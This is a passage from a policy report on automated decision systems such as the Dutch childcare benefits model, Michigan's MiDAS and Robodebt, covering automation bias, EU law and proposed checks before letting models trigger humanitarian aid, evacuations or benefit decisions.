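The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the Dutch House of Representatives' report of a parliamentary inquiry, describes an "all or nothing" rule that caused much of the harm to parents. If parents had not paid their full share of childcare costs, the benefits office could set their allowance to zero and reclaim all of it. An anti-fraud team also stopped payments to whole groups of parents before investigating them individually. In 2004 the government's legal advisers had recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases, but the cabinet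 rejected it, in effect because the benefits office had to apply the rules mechanically.

This case did include a learned model, which from 2013 scored applications for the risk of errors. Officials manually checked those it selected. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that non-Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score and that the officials could not see why a case had scored highly. It also reports that payments stopped as soon as the model selected someone, so officials reviewed the decision only after it had taken effect. The model also gave people with low incomes higher scores, according to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021). These families could receive up to 96% of their childcare costs, so they often had the most to repay.

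The model influenced which families were harmed, but how badly depended on the rules. The authority was already reclaiming whole allowances over small errors before it had the model. Even a model that picked out only applications with real errors would have ruined families, because a missing signature counted as an error. Nobody appears to have published the model's error rate.

People reviewed these decisions at many levels and mostly let them stand. The administrative courts upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of several hundred families in 2017, but ministers thought the case was isolated until further investigations showed otherwise. A second inquiry, by the Dutch House of Representatives (2024), concluded that all three branches of government had been blind to the injustice.

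The compensation scheme then made the opposite error. It paid 44,000 people, and at least 20,000 of them were not victims, according to sources quoted in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The ministry said it could not give a number without reassessing every file. At €30,000 or more each, 20,000 wrong payments would total at least €600 million. Officials had warned about the problem, but their superiors feared another accusation of unfairness. Wrongly giving people money does them much less harm than wrongly taking it away, but without a cap it can still become very expensive.

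#### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

From October 2013 to August 2015, a system called MiDAS decided unemployment fraud cases in Michigan. It searched for discrepancies in claims up to six years old and sent claimants a questionnaire. If they did not answer within ten days, often because they no longer used the account the questionnaire was sent to, MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* reports that MiDAS also imposed large penalties automatically, and that the state later admitted nobody had double-checked the system's conclusions.

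The system produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases. An initial state review found that 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* specifies that the 93% rate applied to findings no human had reviewed.

Fuller state figures, which Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018, allow a rough comparison of decisions made with and without human involvement. The computer alone decided about 40,000 cases, and 85% of its fraud findings were wrong. In about 22,600 cases where a person had some part in the decision, 44% of the fraud findings were wrong, which is still a terrible error rate. Human involvement may have prevented many errors, but staff may also have handled different kinds of cases.

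*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) estimates that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused. Some lost their wages, cars or homes. When claimants went to court, their lawyers found that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the accusations. In January 2024, almost nine years after the case began, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. MiDAS, like Robodebt, followed rules that people had written.

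#### How they compare with aid

| | What did most of the damage | Known error rate | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Averaging annual income over fortnights | Just over 95% of debts differed from the manual figure in a 2014 analysis | The department's own analysis, then tribunals and a court |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Reclaiming whole allowances over small errors | None published | Parents, the Ombudsman, journalists and parliament |
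| MiDAS | Treating discrepancies and silence as fraud | 93% in an initial review | Claimants' lawyers, then a state review |

All three systems required people to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes years after the event, whereas a family that receives cash because of a false flood alarm doesn't have to prove anything. The systems also made tens of thousands of decisions, so one bad rule seriously harmed many people before anyone could stop it.

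The incentives in aid are also different. The Dutch benefits office received €25 million a year for extra checks and had to recoup it by reducing payments. Australia's government expected Robodebt to collect more than A$1 billion, according to LSJ. Each government saved money by making accusations, whether or not they were true, whereas an aid funder saves money when a forecast does not trigger a payment. The three cases are therefore a poor guide to false alarms in aid. They are more useful as a warning about missed disasters, which also save the funder money and leave the people harmed to find the mistake.

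### Whether human reviewers catch errors

Experiments give reasons to doubt that requiring a person to approve each decision is a good safeguard. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice without checking it properly, or to overlook a problem because the computer has not flagged it. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor a simulated flight, some of them with an automated system that usually worked. When the system failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had the same instruments but no automated system. An aid official could likewise overlook a coming disaster because the forecast trigger had not been activated.

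Wrong advice from AI can mislead experts too. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestions were right, but only 20% of the time when they were wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors diagnostic advice from a language model. For one group, the advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases. All the doctors had been trained to use AI, but that group scored 73%, compared with 85% for doctors who saw only sound advice.

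A reviewer may notice an error and still not correct it. In an experiment reported in 2025 by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. It argues that people are generally bad at overseeing algorithms, and that requiring them to do so makes flawed systems seem safe enough to use. The official who signs off also becomes a convenient person to blame. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before using the algorithm. Aid schemes that move review to the design stage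 already do part of this, though few have evidence that their oversight works.

Other studies are more favourable to human reviewers. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied call screeners in a Pennsylvania child-welfare office after a technical fault had given them some wrong risk scores. The screeners did not know about the fault, but they could compare the scores with the caller's account and other records, and they were more likely to depart from a score when it was wrong. In three Dutch experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found that people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert.

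Removing the person can also make decisions worse. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2025) analysed a randomised trial in which a Wisconsin judge saw a risk score for some defendants but not others. The score did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate, and decisions based on the score alone would generally have been worse than the judge's. A review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person alone was better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI alone was better.

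These results fit the explanation that reviewers catch errors when they have information the model lacks and are free to act on it. The Dutch officials could not see the reasons for a score, so they had little to check. Mozambique's weather service knew that its models had failed to predict how quickly storms strengthened near the coast, and residents in Nigeria could see the river rising. Most of the experiments involve one person judging many cases in a row, whereas an aid committee may face one decision in a season and discuss it as a group. That should help the committee concentrate but gives it little practice. No published experiment appears to test reviewers in that position.

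### What the law requires

In the European Union, the main limit on decisions made without human review is Article 22 of the GDPR, the data protection regulation. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

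In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made the article harder to avoid by ruling that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a contract. SCHUFA, the German credit bureau in the case, had argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. By the same reasoning, the article may still apply to an aid agency whose staff routinely sign off on a model's output.

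The EU AI Act also requires developers of systems it classes as high-risk to design them so that people can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, and override or stop them (Article 14). It does not generally require anyone to approve each decision. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, which took effect on 27 July according to the law firm Cooley, postponed it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include AI that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. For some other high-risk systems, the duty starts in 2028, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

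The Dutch model would probably count as high-risk under the AI Act. The Act probably wouldn't cover Robodebt, because its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only carries out rules written by people. The GDPR applies to automated decisions whether or not they use a learned model. A law that regulated only learned models would not cover two of the three cases.

Most aid triggers seem to fall outside both laws. Releasing money for a district based on a river forecast involves no personal data and no decision about a particular person. If a model also chose which households to pay, a European charity using it could come under Article 22. UN agencies follow their own data protection rules and have legal immunities. In practice, a scheme's own plan and its funders set the limits on most aid triggers.

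### What more capable AI changes

Designers have so far had to choose between a committee that can adapt and a trigger that is fast and consistent. A model that reads and weighs reports might be adaptable, fast and consistent. Each morning it could examine forecasts, food prices, clinic records and local news for every district and decide within minutes. In Somalia in 2020, it might have identified that locusts and COVID-19 were driving hunger and that a drought plan needed changing. In Malawi, it might have found reports that farmers had switched to faster-maturing maize.

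Supporters can also argue that people could review such a model's judgement more thoroughly than a committee's. An agency could test the model on a thousand invented crises in an afternoon, which would be impractical with a committee, and donors, governments and local groups could read its answers and object before it controlled any money. If the agency then kept the same version, the model's standards would not shift with fatigue, career worries or new members, as a committee's can. As models improve, a human reviewer may also become more likely to replace a good decision with a bad one.

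The objection is that a trigger works because people can agree on it in advance. Anyone can understand a rule that pays when rainfall forecasts cross a stated probability, and anyone with the data can check whether it should have paid. If people agree instead to let an AI model weigh the circumstances, they can't know in advance what it will decide. The model can give reasons, but they may not be what produced its answer. An insurer would struggle to price the risk, and a community that received nothing would find it hard to show that the model had made a mistake. Thompson and Gibbins advise against building black-box models into critical systems at all.

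A model that also uses news and written assessments is easier to influence than one that uses only satellite rainfall measurements, which false reports can't change. A government that wanted to hide a famine could fill the news with reports of good harvests, and an agency that needed money could write more alarming assessments. If many schemes used the same model, one successful deception or mistaken assumption could affect all of them at once. Testing the model on invented crises would reveal only the weaknesses that the testers thought of. A fixed rule can also produce bad results in a situation nobody foresaw, as it did in Somalia, but people can at least work out beforehand what it will do.

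The two sides disagree less about an AI model that could start aid when a fixed rule did not, but could not withhold aid that the rule required. The wind-speed fallback in the Philippine typhoon framework works the same way. With such a model, donors and communities could still rely on the rule. The cost of the model's mistakes would be capped, and most would still give people useful cash, although each unnecessary payment could leave less money for the next storm.

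## Checks before and after a model may trigger action

An organisation can let a model trigger some actions without handing over the whole decision. The eight steps below are in the order a designer would take them. Aid agencies already practise most of them in some form, though no scheme appears to apply all eight.

| Step | Reason | Sign that it has failed | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sort actions by whether they are reversible and who bears an error | An unneeded payment and an unneeded evacuation do different harm | One threshold governs every action | Judgment, backed by the contrast between aid and benefit cases |
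| 2. Test the model on past events left out of its training | A model can fit old events and fail on new ones | Accuracy falls sharply on the new events, or there are too few to tell | Good evidence from storm and rainfall models |
| 3. Run it without consequences beside the existing process | Old data cannot reveal a late data feed or an unworkable plan | Nobody compares the two sets of decisions | Judgment |
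| 4. Cap the money or authority one activation can use | Errors do harm before anyone notices them | Managers raise the cap without new evidence | Arithmetic, and cases where errors spread |
| 5. Name who may override the model in each direction, and log it | Otherwise whoever is on duty decides | The log has no decisions to hold back | Judgment, since evidence on overrides is thin |
| 6. Keep a reserve for misses | Every model misses some events | The reserve pays no sooner than ordinary relief | Several cases |
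| 7. Let outsiders report a silent trigger | Operators rarely notice their own misses | Complaints reach the press before the operator | Several cases, above all Malawi in 2016 |
| 8. Set an expiry date and re-approve | Crops, rivers and models change | Managers renew without looking at new results | Judgment |

### Reviewing the model together with the action

OCHA has a review process that covers much of the first two steps. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *A Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics in Humanitarian Response* (2019) calls for outside experts to judge whether a model is technically sound, whom its errors could harm, and whether an agency could act on its output. The ethical reviewer fills in a matrix with a row for each person or organisation with a stake in the model, including the affected population, the host government and the donor, and a column for each problem,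 such as false alarms, misses, bias and gaming. The reviewer colours each cell by how bad the consequences would be. For example, a miss may be unacceptable to the people at risk, while a false alarm may be unacceptable to the donor.

The Centre for Humanitarian Data tried its peer review process on two models and found that the process focused too much on technical documents and risked overlooking issues that matter to the decision. The Centre's *An Updated Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics* therefore added detailed guidance for the ethical review and a plan for how the agency would use the model.

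In the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Drought Anticipatory Action Trigger in Niger* (2023), the ethical reviewer considered false alarms more tolerable than misses, because the planned activities would help people even without a drought. That reasoning holds for aid, but not for an action that leaves people worse off. The original matrix has no column for whether an action is reversible, but a designer could use its blank column for this.

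The reviews have often come too late to decide whether a trigger should go live. The review of the Philippine typhoon trigger ran from September 2021, when the UN endorsed the scheme, to July 2022. During that time, the trigger missed Typhoon Rai, which strengthened rapidly. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Typhoon impact model* (2022), the final report of the review, recommended a plan for storms that strengthen rapidly. In Burkina Faso, the Centre reviewed a trigger from a 2021 framework between May and December 2022. The 2019 draft had given one or two months as the expected length of a review. For a review to work as a condition of approval, the fund has to withhold its money until the review is finished.

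The reviews are also weak on independence, because the Centre both runs them and develops triggers for OCHA. It helps that the reviewers are unpaid outsiders who cannot assess their own organisation's models. But under the 2019 draft, the organisation that submitted a model decided whether to publish the findings.

A Red Cross Validation Committee checks each new protocol before the fund will pay for it. IFRC's *Forecast based Action by the DREF* lists the committee's members for 2019, when it reviewed eight protocols. The members came from the British and German Red Cross societies, the movement's Climate Centre and the federation's secretariat. The British and German societies were also supporting other societies' work on forecast-based aid. A designer should want at least one reviewer with no stake in approval, although the committee's makeup doesn't mean that it approved poor triggers.

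Nobody appears to have measured whether reviewed triggers perform better than unreviewed ones. But the Philippine scheme's wind-speed fallback fits the reviewers' advice to plan for missed storms, so review may have improved at least one trigger.

### How many events a test needs

To show with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than one event in ten, a designer needs to see it catch about 30 events in a row. A model that missed exactly one in ten would catch n events in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when n is 29. If each site has an event once every five years, 30 events take 150 site-years, such as 150 years at one site or five years at 30 sites.

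Testing takes longer when sites share weather. If every storm hits three sites, and the model catches or misses all three together, 30 catches amount to only ten separate tests. The designer would then need 450 site-years to get 30 separate tests. A single miss raises the requirement from about 30 separate events to 46. Good models will also often fail, since one that misses only one event in 20 has a nearly four-in-five chance of missing at least one of 30. And a model that fired every season would pass, so the designer has to count false alarms too.

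Real schemes have far less evidence than this. *Malawi Dry Spells Anticipatory Action Trigger* (Meusz, 2022), a review for the UK Government Actuary's Department, examined an OCHA trigger for dry spells in southern Malawi, defined as 14 days with no more than 2 mm of rain in total. Four dry spells occurred in 20 years of data, and the forecast would have caught two, which is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere between about 7% and 93%. The forecast would also have set off the trigger in about nine years when no dry spell followed. OCHA's own analysis had found no significant correlation between dry spells and the number of people in phase 3 or worse, so even a perfect forecast of dry spells might have been a poor guide to hunger.

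A model can also fail in some places even when its national score is good. In northern Niger, the reviewers found the drought forecasts had a low or negative correlation with the rain that fell. A trigger based on negatively correlated forecasts would tend to pay out in wetter years.

For rare events, most designers will never see their model correctly forecast 30 separate events. They can gather more cases by running the model on past weather at many sites, provided they test it on whole storms or seasons left out of the training data. If the evidence is still weak, they should let the model take only actions that would do little harm if the forecast were wrong.

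### Running it without consequences

Running the model alongside the existing process for a trial period mainly tests whether the scheme works in practice. Staff record what the model would have done and what people decided, but the model cannot release money. Most sites will have no flood or drought during a trial season, so the trial provides little evidence of the model's accuracy. It can still reveal problems such as a forecast that arrives after the deadline or a threshold entered in the wrong units.

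The Red Cross fund did a narrower version of this in 2019, before any protocol had activated. It took part in three simulations to check that it could pay national societies quickly, and revised its forms afterwards. Payment was still slow in Djibouti in 2023.

A trial should include choosing the recipients, because a rehearsal that stops at the forecast would miss problems like the one in Ethiopia. According to the *Evaluation Report of OCHA's Anticipatory Action Trigger* (2021), the people who designed the trigger there worked too separately from those deciding where aid should go, and this delayed the work after the trigger fired.

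### Twenty programmes and one flaw

Caps and reserves have to allow for errors that happen together. For example, 20 programmes might each face one event and have a 10% chance of missing it. They could use separate models with unrelated errors, or they could all rely on one model with a 10% chance of containing a flaw that makes every programme miss.

| | Separate models | One model with a common flaw |
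|---|---|---|
| Average number of misses | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of no misses | 12% | 90% |
| Chance of more than five misses | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that all 20 miss | Practically zero | 10% |

The average number of misses is the same either way, so a manager who looked only at that would see no difference. A reserve large enough for five misses would be sufficient about 99% of the time with separate models, but would fall far short one time in ten with the shared model. The other nine times, the shared model would have no misses, which could persuade more programmes to adopt it.

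Real programmes usually fall between these extremes. Two models built by different teams may still use the same satellite data. A designer should therefore trace where each model's data come from and give the reserve a trigger that uses a different source.

The Red Cross federation has had its fund analysed for a related risk. The fund used to set aside the full cost of every plan, as if all of them could trigger in the same year. Bedenham and Wilson (2021), in *Financing the Forecast-based Early Action Protocols*, calculated how many more plans it could support if it accepted a small chance of running out. It had 4.5 million Swiss francs and 11 active plans, and could add eight more with no risk at all. Accepting a 1% risk over the year allowed more:

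| Assumption about the triggers | Plans the fund could add |
|---|---|
| Each fires once in five years, independently | 16 |
| Each fires once in three years, independently | 13 |
| Each fires once in five years, with a 10% correlation | 12 |

Even a weak link between triggers therefore removed a quarter of the extra capacity. The assumed frequency was also doubtful, because five of the eight plans approved in 2019 triggered in 2020. If each plan had an independent 20% chance of triggering in a year, five or more would do so in only about one year in 100. If the chance were one in three, this would still happen in only about one year in 11. The weather may have been unusual, several triggers may have responded to the same conditions, or the designers may have set the thresholds too low. Bedenham and Wilson acknowledged that triggers might fire more often than planned and advised the fund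 to update the analysis regularly.

They suggested that if the fund did run short, it could draw on the federation's main emergency fund or on donors who had promised extra money in advance. Transfers from the main fund would be easy to arrange, but other relief operations depend on the same money.

This analysis covers only activations, so a fund whose trigger never fired would look perfectly safe. Releasing money when the forecast misses a dry spell requires a separate condition, which OCHA's Malawi scheme had. Only $1.4 million, 20% of the total, depended on the forecast. The other $5.6 million depended on satellite observations of a dry spell and could be released even if the forecast trigger had not fired. Meusz thought this division appropriate given the forecast's error rate, but it meant that most of the money would arrive when crops were already short of water. An observed trigger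 can also miss, because a dry spell of 13 days would release nothing.

### Limiting what one activation can do

The Red Cross limits how much its plans can cost and how long they last. When the IFRC launched simplified protocols in 2022, it gave them less than half the budget and lifespan of full ones, which could cost up to 500,000 Swiss francs and last five years, according to Anticipation Hub. The IFRC review suggests raising the budget for simplified protocols that have activated successfully. One success is weak evidence for raising it, since a trigger that is right half the time has an even chance of being right on its first activation.

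A spending cap is not enough when an action affects people in other ways. Robodebt collected money instead of spending it, so a spending cap would not have stopped it. Decisions like these should have a cap on how many people they can affect before someone checks a sample of the results.

### Overrides and silent triggers

A designer should separate checking the calculation from reconsidering the decision. Meusz found that the Malawi process left no room for discretion or appeal, and recommended that a second person check the figures before activation. The checker confirms that staff applied the rule correctly but does not reconsider whether to act, so the check need not cause much delay.

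Who can start or stop an action should also depend on whether it gives people something or takes something away. If it gives them something, a designer can let several officials start it but only one or two stop it. If it takes something away, many people should be able to stop it, and starting it should require more than one person. A forecast that hovers around the threshold could switch the action on and off, so the rules for stopping need care. Thompson and Gibbins found that correcting a forecast's known biases may depend on a single expert, so the rules should name a deputy for that person.

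The log should also cover forecasts that came close to the threshold, and people should write down their reasons before they know how the event turned out.

Outsiders can report a missed event only if they know the trigger exists. OCHA published the definition of its Malawi trigger, which Meusz welcomed because it let others scrutinise the scheme. However, the analysis behind the trigger was hard for non-specialists to follow. A workable arrangement would state the rule in local languages and let people submit evidence, such as photographs of a flooded village or a clinic's malnutrition records. Someone other than the model's operator would have to reply by a fixed date and show the data that had kept the trigger from firing. Malawi's government had no such procedure in 2016 and waited months for a correction.

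The operator should also look for misses. The Niger reviewers recommended continuously comparing the forecasts with observed rainfall. This would catch an unreported drought, but not a harm that doesn't show up in rainfall data, such as a jump in food prices.

### When permission runs out

An expiry date forces someone to decide whether a model should still be allowed to trigger action, but the date can fall when the model is most needed. The Pakistan Red Crescent's simplified flood protocol was due to expire at the end of July 2025, at the height of the monsoon. The federation extended it to 31 October, so it remained in force until a full protocol replaced it. A date after the flood season would have avoided the problem. No simplified protocol had gone through re-approval when the IFRC review appeared in November 2025, so there is little evidence of whether re-approval finds errors.

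A model's permission to trigger action should end early if its supplier retrains it or a weather centre replaces the forecast that feeds it. The designer then has to test the threshold again. The reviewers of the typhoon model asked its developers to number every version and list the data it used. The CDAC Network's *SAFE AI Framework* for humanitarian organisations recommends contracts that require suppliers to announce changes to a model and let the buyer audit it. The buyer and supplier have to agree these terms before the model goes into use.

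Before re-approving a trigger, reviewers should compare how often it fired with how often its designers expected it to, and check whether it fired for the right events. One practitioner told Thompson and Gibbins about adjusting thresholds until the trigger fired at the desired rate. This controls the budget, but a trigger that fires once every five years, as planned, can still fire in the wrong year every time.

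### Early cash, evacuation and benefits

The same steps give a model very different powers in three decisions.

| | Early cash before a flood | Forced evacuation | Stopping someone's benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears a wrong action | Mainly the donor | The people who have to leave | The recipient |
| Who bears a failure to act | Flooded households | People left in danger | Mainly the taxpayer |
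| Whether people can undo a wrong action | They have no need to, since households keep the money | They can return home, but not recover lost work or stolen goods | The agency can repay the money, but not undo an eviction |
| What the model may do alone | Release a capped payment | Warn officials and start preparations | Select a case for a caseworker |

**Early cash** is the best candidate for automatic release, especially where ordinary relief is slow or unlikely. Testing will probably fall well short of 30 separate events, but money released on a false alarm still goes to poor people, and the cap limits the loss. The scheme should let the model release one payment, then require fresh approval before the next. If the model misses a flood, local officials could start a payment from the reserve, using river gauges that do not depend on the forecast. Only a named person could stop a payment,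 and only for a stated reason such as a faulty data feed. The model's permission should expire between flood seasons.

**Forced evacuation.** Thompson and Gibbins place evacuation among the actions that need high confidence. The cost-loss rule could instead justify evacuating at a low probability, because doing so may save lives. At a 20% chance of a deadly flood, four evacuations in five would be unnecessary, but the fifth might save hundreds of people. The rule does not determine who should pay for the unnecessary evacuations, or whether the police should force people to leave.

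A model could send warnings, alert bus drivers and open shelters by itself, because officials can cancel these steps with little loss. An official with legal authority should order any evacuation, after checking facts that may be missing from the model's data, such as whether the road is open and whether the hospital can move its patients. The official must also be able to order an evacuation when the model has predicted nothing. If the model recommends evacuation and the official refuses, the official should log the reason immediately. Where a flood could arrive before anyone can reach the official, the government should name deputies in advance and send an automatic public warning, which lets people leave without forcing them to. A reserve fund should pay for wages and livestock lost because of a false alarm, or people may refuse to leave the next time.

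**Stopping benefits.** The model should not be able to stop payments on its own. Wrongly stopping a payment may leave someone unable to buy food that week, whereas if the model misses an overpayment, the government loses some money and can usually investigate later. The agency also has many cases on which to test the model. It can let the model select cases for a month while payments continue, then have caseworkers examine a random sample without seeing the model's conclusions.

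To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the selections are wrong, the agency would need to check about 300 of them and find no errors. A small team could do this in a few weeks, whereas a flood scheme might wait decades for 30 events. Even a 1% error rate would harm 100 of every 10,000 people selected, so passing the test would justify using the model to choose cases for investigation, but not to decide them.

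A caseworker should then obtain evidence, tell the recipient what it is, and allow time for a reply. If the recipient does not answer, the caseworker should try to reach them another way before treating silence as proof. The agency should begin with a small number of cases each week and expand only after seeing the results of the first appeals. It should use its reserve to make emergency payments to anyone it has wrongly cut off. If a caseworker has not decided by the deadline, or the model's permission has expired, the benefits continue.
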